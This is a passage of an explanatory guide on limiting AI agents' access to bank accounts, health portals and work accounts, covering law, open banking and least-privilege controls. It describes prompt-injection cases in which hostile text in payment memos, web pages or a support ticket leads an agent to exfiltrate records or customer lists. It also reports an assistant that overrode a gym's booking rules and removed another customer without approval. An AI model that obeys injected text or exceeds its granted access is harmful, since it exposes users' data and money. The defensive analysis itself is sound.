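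In late October, Bank of America emailed customers urging them never to share their username and password with another person or an outside service, including an AI tool (Slashdot, *Bank of America Kindly Asks That You Don't Share Your Password*, 2026). Keverenge (2026) notes in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* that customers who voluntarily give an agent access could be responsible for what it does, subject to consumer protection law.

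Other banks are moving the opposite way, so what an agent can do with a user's money depends heavily on which bank the user chooses, as Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*.

A ban works only if the bank recognises the agent. If Ward is right about detection, a user who stays signed in to a bank can't count on the bank to keep the agent out.

### Password or data connection

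Suppose a user wants to know how much they spent on printer supplies this year. If they share their bank password, the task might run like this:

1. The user types the bank username and password into an AI assistant, and the company behind it stores them.
2. The agent opens the bank's website in a remote browser and enters them.
3. If the bank texts a code, the user passes it on.
4. The bank starts a session, and the agent reads the list of transactions. The same menu offers transfers, new payees and changes to the user's contact details.

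A data connection gives the same answer by another route:

1. The user picks their bank in the assistant's settings, which sends them to the bank's own website.
2. The user signs in there, so the assistant never receives the password.
3. The user agrees to share particular data, such as the transactions in one account.
4. The bank issues a token to the assistant's company, or to an aggregator, a firm that links apps to many banks.
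5. The company uses the token to request the transactions, and the bank sends them.

An agent in the user's own signed-in browser is a third case. The user keeps the password secret, but the agent can do nearly everything it could with the password.

| | Shared password | Browser signed in to the bank | Read-only data connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can see | Everything the customer can | Everything the customer can | The data the customer agreed to share |
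| Whether it can move money | Yes, unless the bank adds a check it can't pass | Yes, unless the bank adds a check it can't pass | No |
| What the bank sees | A customer signing in, perhaps from an unfamiliar computer | A customer at their usual computer | Requests from a company it can identify |
| How the user ends access | Change the password and close open sessions | Sign out | Withdraw consent at the bank |

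Bank of America's *Third Party App/Service Data Sharing* warns that a service with the customer's password may keep reading the account after the customer stops using the service. Customers can view and remove services that use the bank's data connection from a list the bank provides. Services that sign in with the password don't appear on that list, so an empty list doesn't prove that no service has access. Cutting off a service's access doesn't delete the data it has already copied.

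Sharing a password can also leave the user locked out of their own account. Сизов (2026), in *Bank of America*, points out that the bank may mistake the agent for a thief and lock it.

A read-only connection still needs some care. If it includes the full account and routing numbers, anyone who obtains them may be able to set up a debit from the account by other means. Budgeting doesn't require those numbers, so it is better to leave them out if the bank allows it. Strangers can also get text to the agent, because someone who sends the user a cent can often attach a message. That message could contain an injected instruction, though there is little room for one.

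As with any connector, the limit does not cover a browser signed in to the bank or a mailbox that can reset the bank password.

### What open-banking rules require

"Open banking" means that banks share data, and in some countries accept payment requests, through interfaces that other companies can use with the customer's consent. In the United States, the legal basis is section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which entitles customers to information about their own accounts. The status of the rule that would put section 1033 into practice is unresolved.

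The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, issued that rule in October 2024. It required banks to share customers' data for free with companies those customers had authorised. Banks sued at once. Under new leadership, the CFPB reopened the rule in August 2025, and that October a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing it during the review.

In August 2026, the CFPB sent a proposed replacement to the White House for review, which is generally one of the last steps before the public can comment on a proposal (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review*, 2026). The text was not yet public. Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reports that experts expect another lawsuit, from either the banks or the financial technology companies, depending on what the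 new rule allows banks to charge.

Two of the points under review could determine whether AI companies can use data connections at all. DLA Piper's *CFPB rulemaking on personal financial data rights* (2025) explains that the CFPB is considering whether to limit data requests on a customer's behalf to those with a legal duty to act in the customer's best interest. Most AI companies have accepted no such duty. The bureau may also lift the ban on fees, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*. High fees could give AI companies that can't afford the safe connection a reason to ask customers for their passwords instead.

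Even the 2024 rule, which was about information, would not have required a bank to let an agent make payments from inside a customer's online account.

British law goes further. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a company can obtain authorisation to read account data, to start payments, or both. The customer approves the access with their own bank, and the bank may refuse an authorised company only for justified reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access. The largest banks must also support variable recurring payments, a type of permission for moving money between a customer's own accounts. The customer sets a maximum for each payment and for each period, and the bank rejects anything above it. To use these rights, an AI company must obtain authorisation itself or work through a company that has it.

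### Who bears the loss?

If an agent with the user's bank password mistakenly pays 900 dollars on a 90-dollar electricity bill, a user in the United States will probably bear the loss unless the electricity company returns the money.

The relevant federal rule, Regulation E, protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers, which it defines as transfers started by someone other than the consumer, without actual authority, from which the consumer gets no benefit. But it excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable if, for example, a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority they received.

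Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so an AI agent does not qualify. A court might treat the AI company as the person who made the transfer, or treat the agent as a tool the consumer used to make it. Either way, the consumer would probably bear the loss. It is less clear whether someone who signs in personally and lets an agent use the session has "given" it the means of access.

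A hijacking is harder to judge. If an injected instruction makes the agent send 900 dollars to a criminal, the bank can argue that the agent merely exceeded its authority, as the co-worker did. The customer can reply that a criminal caused the transfer, and that under the commentary a transfer is unauthorised when someone obtained the means of access from the consumer by fraud. The bank would answer that the criminal never had the password.

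The customer is in a better position if thieves steal the password from the AI company and use it themselves, because the customer never gave the thieves the password. Regulation E then limits the loss to 50 dollars if the customer tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and generally to 500 dollars after that. A customer who doesn't report the theft within 60 days of its appearing on a statement can lose more. The bank can't raise these limits by calling the customer careless. The statute behind the regulation also voids any agreement that waives the customer's rights, so Bank of America's warning about responsibility can't override the limits.

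In Britain, who bears the loss from a payment depends on whether the customer authorised it. If they didn't, they usually lose at most £35, but they may bear the whole loss if they were grossly negligent with their security details. A bank might argue that giving a password to an AI assistant is grossly negligent. If an authorised company starts a payment without the customer's consent, the bank must refund the customer first and then recover the money from the company if it was at fault. This is a good reason to use an authorised company rather than share a password.

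A separate British scheme covers authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks a customer into sending money. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund most victims up to £85,000 per claim, less an excess of up to £100, normally within five business days. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. The scheme does not cover an agent's overpayment to an honest electricity company, because nobody committed fraud. It also does not clearly cover a payment to a criminal that the agent made because of injected text, since the software was deceived and the customer was not.

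An agent can also cause problems by failing to make a payment. Chana Schoenberger, American Banker's editor-in-chief, imagined an agent that reports buying a plane ticket when it hasn't, so the traveller finds out at the airport. Rules about transfers don't help in that case because no transfer took place.

Lawmakers or courts will have to fill these gaps. According to Albu, US officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise autonomous systems and who is liable when something goes wrong. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents' transactions to test consumer protection law and perhaps lead to litigation. Until the law is settled, users are safest assuming they will pay for whatever the agent does with the access they gave it.

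### Four levels of access

Because refunds are so uncertain, the amount of money the agent can reach matters a great deal. Suppose a user has 2,000 dollars in a current account and 30,000 dollars in savings at the same bank. The table uses the same invented rate as before, one hijack in twenty years, and assumes that each hijack takes as much as the agent's access allows.

| Access | Most the agent could move | Average yearly loss |
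|---|---|---|
| Balances and transactions only | $0 | $0 |
| A separate account with $200 | $200 | $10 |
| Known payees, up to $500 a month | $500 in a month | $25 |
| Full access | $32,000 | $1,600 |

**Access to balances and transactions only** is enough for budgeting, spotting forgotten subscriptions and warning that an account is about to run out. The agent can recommend a transfer, but the user has to make it. The remaining risks are leaks and bad advice. A list of transactions can reveal a person's doctor, employer and religion, so the zero in the table refers only to financial loss.

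**A separate account** suits errands that need a payment. It should have its own login, preferably at another bank, because one login usually opens all of a customer's accounts at the same bank. The user should also turn off overdrafts and automatic top-ups from savings, because otherwise an account holding 200 dollars can lose far more than that. An agent that pays with this account's debit card could buy the ink cartridge without seeing the savings.

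One option is to let the agent pay existing payees, such as the landlord and the electricity company, up to a cap, but not add new ones. A criminal would gain little from hijacking the agent, because the money could go only to those payees. Mistakes such as a double rent payment would remain possible, but it is much easier to get money back from a landlord than from a thief. The bank, not the agent, has to enforce both the payee list and the cap.

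The largest US banks do not offer this to outside agents. Ward points out that corporate treasury systems already give software limited, logged authority to move money, and thinks consumer agents will need similar permissions with limits set by the bank. If a bill is the same every month, the user can schedule the payment at the bank without the agent.

**Full access** is probably unnecessary for any household errand. It saves the user from approving an occasional large transfer, but large transfers are the payments most worth taking a minute to check.

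Robinhood, a US brokerage, already offers something close to the separate account. In May 2026, it launched trading by AI agents and a credit card for them. According to American Banker, Robinhood keeps the agent's money in a dedicated account and lets the customer set firm spending limits and shut the agent off with one tap. If a customer puts 500 dollars in that account, an agent hijacked by injected text can't reach the rest of their savings.

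These controls limit the size of the loss but don't improve the agent's decisions. An agent can lose the whole 500 dollars on poor trades without breaking a limit, and the off button helps only if the customer notices in time. Under Robinhood's terms, the user assumes "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, praised the controls but said that regulators still have to agree on who is responsible when an agent fails or enables fraud.

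### Are the banks protecting customers or deposits?

The banks have a sound case against agents that sign in with a customer's password. They built their fraud checks for people, and they can't yet tell a helpful agent from a hijacked one or a thief. Ward points out that a bank has to stop every fraudulent transaction because a criminal needs only one to get through. If a bank let agents make payments now, it would also have to settle disputes under rules that leave unclear who should pay. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that the big banks still let outside agents see accounts, so customers keep part of the benefit.

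The banks also have a lot of money at stake. Albu reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold 1.6 trillion dollars in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks 47 billion dollars a year, close to half of their combined earnings. The average US current account pays 0.1%, while an agent could automatically move spare cash to accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. At 3.3%, a customer with 10,000 dollars in spare cash would earn 330 dollars a year in interest instead of 10.

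This would be a useful service, and banks have told regulators that they worry about it. JPMorgan is keeping outside agents out until its own tools are ready, and critics can fairly ask whether it will then admit them on equal terms. Some smaller banks already admit agents, which weakens the claim that nobody can do so safely, though these banks may be accepting more risk to win customers.

Mass withdrawals could also affect the wider financial system. Albu reports that the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo argued that widespread use of such agents could erode the cheap deposits that banks use to fund loans. Experts interviewed in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) think technical hurdles and customers' inertia will prevent agents from causing mass withdrawals any time soon.

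The same disagreement appears in the debate over data sharing. The Consumer Bankers Association's *CBA Welcomes CFPB’s Decision to Revise Biden-Era Section 1033 Rule* argues that the 2024 rule forced banks to share data broadly, creating real risks of fraud and breaches. FinRegLab (2025), a research organisation, told the CFPB that customer-directed data transfers are pivotal to innovation and competition. Both can be true, so the form of access matters a great deal. A token with narrow permissions creates much less risk than a password and still lets a rival company compete for the customer.

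With read-only access, a customer loses less from the block than you would expect from the interest figures. The agent can find the idle 10,000 dollars and a better account, and the customer can move the money in a few minutes. But the agent can't shift cash back and forth every week to cover bills and earn interest in between.

For that, the bank would have to confirm what Athinathan calls the agent's identity, meaning that the right agent is acting for the right customer, with permission, and doing what the customer meant. What the customer meant is the hardest part to check, but a bank can allow small payments without solving that problem, because a cap limits the damage when the agent has misunderstood. Banks therefore have a much stronger case for refusing to let agents use customers' passwords than for refusing a capped permission that customers could grant and withdraw at the bank.

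## How much access to health records is reasonable?

For most health questions, an agent needs only a document the user has exported from their health record, or at most a read-only connection to a few types of record. It rarely needs to work in a signed-in patient portal, the website where patients read their results and communicate with clinic staff.

### Why health records differ from bank accounts

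Nobody can take back a diagnosis once a stranger has read it, and it may stay sensitive for decades, whereas a bank can sometimes refund stolen money and can replace a card number.

A read-only limit is less useful for health records than for a bank account, where it stops the agent from moving money. An agent that can only read health records can still leak them, which can be most of the harm. Health records also have no equivalent of a separate bank account holding only 200 dollars, so the user has to limit the possible loss by showing the agent fewer records.

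A leak can harm other people too. Many portals let users open a child's or elderly parent's record from the same sign-in, so an agent in that session can reach those records as well. The user's own record may also describe relatives' illnesses under family history.

### What an agent can do in a patient portal

Portals differ, but many offer the actions below. The middle column marks those where a mistake could directly change someone's treatment.

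| Action | Could it affect care? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read results and notes | Not directly | A leak, or a misreading that the user acts on |
| Message a clinician | Yes | The message describes a symptom the patient doesn't have |
| Request a prescription | Yes | The agent asks for an old dose or a drug the patient has stopped taking |
| Change a booking | Yes | The patient loses an appointment and waits months for another |
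| Share records with a person or app | Not directly | The recipient keeps access after the task ends |

Clinic staff will catch some of these mistakes. For example, someone normally reviews a prescription request, though perhaps quickly if it looks routine. But an appointment cancellation may take effect at once, and the clinic may have given the slot to another patient by the time the user notices.

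A false message is harder to catch because it comes from the patient's own account. If the agent tells the clinic that the patient has stopped taking a blood pressure drug, when the patient has only switched brands, the doctor may prescribe a different drug.

### Tests and incidents so far

A brief search found no published tests or reported incidents involving a patient's own agent in a signed-in health portal, though some may exist. The risks in the table are therefore inferred from what portals allow and how agents behave on other sites.

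The closest test is *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which evaluates agents on healthcare administration tasks. Most of these are staff tasks, so the results wouldn't show how often an agent misuses a patient's account.

*ATBench* (2026), a collection of agent runs for safety testing, includes a run in which a user asks the agent to mark a COVID-19 test as positive "based on confirmed lab results", and the agent does so. The system accepts the change, but its reply describes the result as unverified and includes a conflicting negative record from the laboratory. The agent made this mistake without any injected instruction. The example comes from a benchmark, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen in clinics.

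The industry's own trials may provide more evidence. *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) reports that these companies are trying agents on work such as referrals and insurers' approvals. According to *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026), Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, thinks health systems must either block patients' agents or build their own.

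### Limiting a connection by type of record

A connection that follows the SMART on FHIR standard can give much narrower access than a portal session. FHIR is a format that sorts health records into types, such as allergies, immunisations and observations (which include laboratory results and blood pressure readings). SMART uses OAuth tokens to control access to each type.

HL7's *SMART App Launch* standard sets out how to write an app's permissions. In "patient/Observation.rs", "patient" limits access to one patient, "Observation" is the type of record, and "rs" allows the app to read (r) and search (s) those records. Other letters allow an app to create (c), update (u) or delete (d) records.

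| Permission | What the app can do |
|---|---|
| patient/AllergyIntolerance.rs | Read one patient's allergies |
| patient/Observation.rs, with a laboratory filter | Read one patient's laboratory results, but not other observations |
| patient/*.rs | Read everything available about one patient |
| user/*.cruds | Read and change everything the user can access |

The provider's server enforces these limits, as it does for other OAuth tokens. The difference between "patient" and "user" permissions matters for families because, as HL7 explains, a "user" permission covers all the data the user can access, which for a parent may include a child's record.

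The asterisk also covers types of record that the provider adds later, so a patient who approves it today could be sharing genetic data next year. Write permissions can be broader than they sound, too. An app that only needs to add blood pressure readings has to ask for permission to add every kind of observation.

HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* describes what American health record systems should support. The permissions it requires for each record type allow only reading and searching, so a provider can follow the guide without letting any app change a record. Servers must also let users approve only some of the permissions an app requests. But people often choose "select all" when they can, so HL7 advises developers to request only what their app needs.

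Even a narrow permission can reveal a lot, since a medication list may show that someone has HIV or depression without including a diagnosis. The guide recommends a separate permission for doctors' notes but doesn't require it, so some systems may offer only access to all documents.

### What the AI companies connect to

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all let consumers in the United States connect health data to their AI products. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* lists connections to Apple Health, supported patient portals, the clinic chain One Medical and the laboratory testing company Function Health. Claude also connects to Apple Health and Function Health, and to Android Health Connect, according to Fortune's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (2026).

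Claude uses HealthEx, a start-up that gathers a patient's medical records from different providers. Microsoft's Copilot Health uses HealthEx too, and Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot Health* also lists Function and more than 50 wearable devices. Copilot Health was still in preview in June.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can change | Its own health profile of the user | Nothing through HealthEx, whose listed tools only get or search records | Its own health profile of the user |
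| Where it can use the data | Any conversation, with permission | Conversations with the connector | A separate health space |
| Does the company train models on connected data? | No | No | No |

ChatGPT cannot change a provider's records or write to Apple Health. If a user tells it that they have stopped taking a drug, it updates only its own list, not the doctor's. As with any connector, these limits don't apply to a browser signed in to the portal.

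HealthEx may later do more than read records. Its connector listing, Anthropic's *HealthEx*, warns that Anthropic doesn't control which tools developers offer and can't verify that they won't change. HealthEx plans to let people book appointments and refill prescriptions, according to its announcement in Santélog's *HealthEx Partners with Anthropic to Turn Patients’ Scattered Medical Records*. Users who connected it only to read records should check its permissions again when those features arrive.

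The companies also differ in how far they separate health data from other data. Copilot Health stores its conversations apart from other Copilot chats and doesn't share them with the general assistant. Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* adds that the service consults connected records during conversations without storing them, but keeps the conversations for 18 months by default.

OpenAI also began by keeping health data in a separate space, but now lets ChatGPT use it in other conversations. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 70% of early users' health-related conversations took place outside that space. ChatGPT can now consider a user's allergy when suggesting a restaurant. This is convenient, but it can bring private health data into a task where the agent also reads strangers' web pages. OpenAI checks that any sharing through another connected service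 matches the user's request, and may ask for confirmation.

At the July launch, ChatGPT asked by default before using connected health data. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general setting for plugins, which allows "low-risk actions" unless the user changes it. Users who want to approve each use can choose "Always ask" in the Health settings. That choice matters more now that OpenAI is extending Health to its personal agents, as Austria (2026) reports in *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work*.

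After a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but details in past conversations remain until the user deletes those conversations.

### When health privacy law stops applying

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers most healthcare providers, health insurers and companies that handle health data for them. It doesn't cover every company that holds a medical record.

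When a patient asks a hospital to send records to an app of their choice, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but not the app's, unless HIPAA also covers the app's maker. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) says the hospital generally can't refuse because it dislikes the app's privacy practices, even if the app stores data without encryption.

HIPAA generally doesn't cover the consumer products. Microsoft notes that the law doesn't apply to most wellness products sold directly to consumers. OpenAI offers the contract that HIPAA requires from companies handling data for a hospital only with its separate products for healthcare organisations and clinicians.

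The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act against an app company that breaks its privacy promises or has unreasonably weak security. Under the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule, companies that keep personal health records not covered by HIPAA must tell users about breaches. A breach can include sharing identifiable health information without the user's authorisation, as well as theft by outsiders.

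b.well's *The Higher Floor* argues that patients gain protection when their data leaves HIPAA. b.well makes software that connects people to their records, so it has an interest in the answer. It is right that the data doesn't enter a lawless space. But HIPAA restricts in advance what a hospital may disclose, while much of the protection outside it depends on what the company has promised. A breach notice also can't make the information private again.

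*US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a proposal in Congress to ban the sale of health data that people enter into AI systems.

In the European Union, protection depends much less on who holds the record. The General Data Protection Regulation treats health data as a special category, and an AI company that receives it generally needs the person's explicit consent or another specific legal ground. Europeans have also had less access to these products. According to *What is ChatGPT Health*, OpenAI offered an earlier version in all its supported countries except those in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

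### Preparing for an appointment

Suppose a user takes thyroid tablets, has felt tired for months and is seeing their doctor next week. They want a one-page summary and some questions to ask. Their portal login also gives access to their daughter's record.

| Access | What it adds | What could leak | What the agent could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exported laboratory report | An explanation of the latest results | That report | Nothing in the portal |
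| A read-only connection to laboratory results and medications | Trends over several years and possible effects of other drugs | Those records, for one patient | Nothing in the provider's record |
| A signed-in portal with open browsing | Notes, messages, bookings and current medical advice | Both family members' records | Messages, bookings, prescription requests and sharing |

**One exported document** is enough for a useful start. The user downloads their latest blood test, removes their name and date of birth, and uploads it to a chat with no connected accounts or live browsing. The agent can explain that a thyroid result is slightly outside the normal range and suggest asking a doctor whether the thyroid medication dose is still right. It can't tell from one test whether the result has changed, but the user can add last year's report.

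OpenAI promises not to train on records connected through Health or on conversations that use them, but this promise doesn't cover files uploaded in other conversations. Those conversations follow the user's general training setting, so the user should check it before uploading a report.

A limited connection could show that the results began to drift two years ago. If the medication list includes iron tablets, the agent might also point out that iron can interfere with how the body absorbs thyroid medicine. But the record probably won't mention iron bought without a prescription, and it may still list a drug the user no longer takes. Austria warns that health suggestions can sound complete even when the records behind them are not. The user should therefore check the medication list before relying on the summary.

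The connection is most useful for someone with a long history at several clinics, who would otherwise have to collect dozens of files. For a question about one blood test, it exposes years of records to save a few minutes. If the user needs it only for this appointment, they can disconnect it afterwards.

**A signed-in portal with open browsing** lets the agent read the doctor's last note, look up current advice and move the appointment if the time no longer suits. Strangers usually can't post in a patient portal, so the portal alone exposes the agent to less hostile text than a mailbox does. Open browsing removes much of that advantage, because a page about tiredness could carry an injected instruction to send out the daughter's record or share the user's own with an outside app, and the agent might follow it.

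Most users don't need to take that risk to prepare for an appointment. They can download the doctor's note, give it to the agent, and change the booking themselves. Portal access is easier to justify for someone who struggles to use the website, perhaps because of poor eyesight. They could give the agent a browser profile signed in only to the portal, block other sites if the product allows it, and have someone they trust check each message or booking before the agent submits it.

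## How much access to work accounts is reasonable?

An employee should not run a browsing agent in a browser signed in to work accounts unless the employer has agreed. An employer that wants an agent to do office work can give it its own account. That account should have access only to the systems the job requires, and a person should approve anything before the agent sends, exports or deletes it.

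### What changes when the accounts belong to an employer

Many employers run a central sign-in service. An employee who signs in to it in the morning can open email, shared files, the customer database and the expenses system all day without entering another password. It works like the "Continue with Google" button, but for most of the employer's systems. These services often have a page that links to every application the employee may use, so an agent in that browser can easily find where the company keeps its customer records.

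In the earlier example with eight accounts, a security key kept the agent out of the employer's systems. The key gives much less protection in a work browser, because the employee has already signed in with it. Borah points out that an agent working inside existing sessions also produces no unusual sign-in for the company's security team to notice.

A household user mostly risks their own money and messages, but a support worker's account might give an agent access to the names, addresses and orders of 40,000 customers, none of whom chose to use one. Under European data protection law, a company normally needs a contract with any outside firm that processes personal data on its behalf. An employee who connects a personal AI subscription to a work account usually has no such contract and no authority to sign one for the company.

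Outsiders also write much of what employees read. Anyone can send a support ticket, a job application or an invoice, and suppliers may comment on shared documents. The company can't close these channels, and its existing filters may not help. Borah notes that in the attack on Claude in Chrome that began with an inbox summary, a company's web filter would rate the hostile email as harmless because a human could read it safely.

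The employee may not have the authority to let the agent in. Employers give people accounts for their own work, and many forbid sharing them. *Back to the Future*, by staff at the US standards agency NIST, warns that people now commonly give agents their work passwords, which leaves gaps in accountability. If the agent deletes a contract, the company's records show that the employee did it.

### Acting for an employee or as itself

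A company that sets up an agent has to decide whose permissions the agent will use. According to Microsoft, teams consistently fail to settle this clearly, and the confusion shows up when they investigate an incident.

With delegated access, the agent acts on behalf of a particular employee. It receives a token and can do only what both the employee's permissions and the token allow. If the employee can read and delete tickets but the token covers only reading, the agent can only read them. An agent with its own identity has a separate account, as a new employee would, and its permissions need not match anyone else's.

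A separate identity can be more dangerous if the agent has more access than the people who give it tasks, because they can use it to do things they couldn't do themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives an invented example. An organisation lets an agent install security updates and gives it permission to change files on every computer. A malicious employee from outside the IT team asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, and the organisation loses a record it would need to investigate an attack. The employee misuses the agent's access in the same way that the customer misused the compiler's in Hardy's example.

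Permissions are harder to set when an agent combines data. An agent that can read sales figures and staff records might write a summary that reveals a colleague's bonus to someone allowed to see only the sales figures. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to judge the sensitivity of data an agent has combined and how to decide who may see the result. They also asked how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

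### Should companies block AI browsers?

In December 2025, analysts at the advisory firm Gartner told heads of information security to block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, Gartner's reasons for the pause include prompt injection and the risk that agents will reason badly, make expensive mistaken purchases or enter company passwords on a fake website. Gartner also expected some employees to have the agent complete their compulsory security training.

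Gartner does not appear to have revised the advice since. One of its reasons is now weaker, because the best models resist many more injections than they did in 2025. But an agent can still make mistakes without any attacker, such as ordering the wrong laptops.

Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025), an opinion piece, calls a blanket ban futile because the technology has already spread through companies. A ban on separate AI browsers also doesn't cover the agents now built into Chrome and Edge, or extensions such as Claude in Chrome, so the employer has to turn those off too. Some staff may then paste customers' emails into a chatbot on their own phones, where the company can't see or limit what happens.

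Those are good reasons to offer staff an approved alternative, but they don't make a signed-in work browser safer. A company can block agents from employees' signed-in browsers within days, while separate accounts and roles may take months to set up. It can start with the block and keep it in place after agents have their own accounts.

### Microsoft's advice, step by step

Microsoft's guidance of July 2026 sets out what managed use involves:

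1. Give each agent its own identity, a written purpose and a named person who is responsible for it. Agents should not share a key, because the company then can't tell which one acted or cut one off without affecting the others.
2. Build roles around small tasks, such as "Create a draft ticket", and use separate roles for reading and writing. Require extra approval for deletions, exports and changes to permissions.
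3. Limit each role by place, type of data and operation. A role might cover one support queue, exclude documents labelled confidential and allow only reading.
4. Make a list of approved tools and let the agent use only those.
5. Keep the agent's everyday permissions minimal. If a task needs more, grant it for that task alone and have it expire automatically.
6. Make every system check the agent's permissions on each request, even if another system has already checked them.
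7. Record which agent acted, in what role, on whose behalf and what it changed. Saving only the agent's written answers is useless for an investigation.
8. Practise shutting the agent off and reversing its work, and review its permissions regularly.

Microsoft recommends that companies inventory their agents' identities and remove broad roles over the next 30 to 90 days. It also recommends that they set up task-based roles, approved tools and full logs before expanding their use of agents.

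The fifth and eighth steps address a common way that access grows. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role because the job seems harmless and the role is quick to assign. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it adds write permission, often more than the job requires, and nobody goes back to narrow the access. Microsoft also warns against judging each permission alone, because access to email, files and a code repository may each look reasonable but together allow a damaging chain of actions.

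Microsoft sells agents, as well as identity, monitoring and data protection products that companies could use to follow this advice. It offers no measurements of how much each step reduces harm. Even advocates of least privilege evidently find it hard to apply. Christodorescu and colleagues list an attack that extracted data from Microsoft's own Copilot among failures of the principle.

The advice also doesn't fully fit browsing agents. It suits an agent whose tools have specific functions, such as creating a draft, which the company can allow or block one by one. A browsing agent clicks and types, and permission to click covers nearly everything on the page. The company therefore has to limit what the agent's account can do and which sites its browser can open.

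### What government agencies advise

Government agencies, which don't sell these products, recommend many of the same controls. The hypothetical firewall case comes from joint guidance that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May with the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies recommend giving each agent a distinct identity and credentials that expire when the job is done. They also say the people who design or run the system should decide when an agent needs approval, rather than leaving that to the agent.

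The agencies are stricter than Microsoft about which tasks to give an agent. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider first whether they could simplify the task or drop it. Taken literally, this would exclude a lot of office work, including many support queues, because a customer's complaint may mention an address or an illness. Companies that use agents for such work accept a risk that the agencies advise against, even if they limit the account carefully.

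In May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said an agent isn't ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. It published more practical advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace this interim advice.

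Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC, in its August advice, counts signed-in sessions, keys and OAuth permissions as part of an agent's "blast radius", meaning everything the agent could damage.

The NCSC recommends credentials with the shortest workable lifetime. A separate program can add them to the agent's requests so that the agent never holds them. Where possible, the agent's network should block every connection except those the job needs. For ChatGPT, an employer can partly achieve this by turning on Lockdown Mode for its workspace. The NCSC suggests running early experiments in office hours, when people can watch. Organisations should also be able to halt an agent immediately, which may mean cutting its network access as well as stopping the program.

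NIST is still working out its advice on agent identity. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper by Booth and colleagues drew over 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a summary of the responses and is still collecting comments, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the centre's current term for AI.) The project covers agents that companies run themselves and leaves individuals' agents for a possible later stage, so it won't soon help someone who wants to use their own agent at work.

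### An agent that changed someone else's booking

A brief search found no documented case in which a browsing agent did harm through an employee's account and the cause was established. The closest case involves a business's booking system, but the agent was working for a customer.

On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) considers the incident an example of unintended behaviour, in which an agent completes its task in a way the user did not intend.

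The booking system evidently accepted changes it should have refused. Workplace systems often accept such changes by design, because some employees need to make them. An office manager, for example, may have permission to cancel anyone's meeting room booking. If they ask an agent in their browser to find a room for ten o'clock, it could cancel a colleague's booking to free one. If the agent had its own account that could only book empty rooms and cancel its own bookings, it would have to report that no room was available.

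Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, describe similar mistakes, such as overwriting the wrong files or sending information to the wrong people. They expect these mistakes to be more common when a request is vague, when part of the page is hidden, or when each step depends on the last. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often the mistakes happen.

### An agent that sorts support tickets

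Suppose the shop that sells the ink cartridges receives 200 support tickets a day. It wants an agent to judge how urgent each one is, suggest a team to handle it and draft a reply.

A support worker could run the agent in their everyday work browser. The worker's sign-in also opens their mailbox, the refund system and the database of 40,000 customers, which has an export button.

The other option is to give the agent its own account in the ticket system. The account can read one queue and save draft replies and internal notes, but it can't send or export anything. Some ticket systems have a similar role for staff who advise colleagues but don't answer customers. The agent works in a separate browser profile that can open only the ticket system and loads no outside images. Without that last restriction, it could leak tickets through a web address, as in the ShadowLeak attack.

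Now an attacker sends a ticket about a jammed printer, with a note further down saying that support must attach the full customer list to close the case. An agent that follows the note in the worker's browser could open the database, export the list and send it, but with its own account it can't open the database, and the ticket system rejects any attempt to send.

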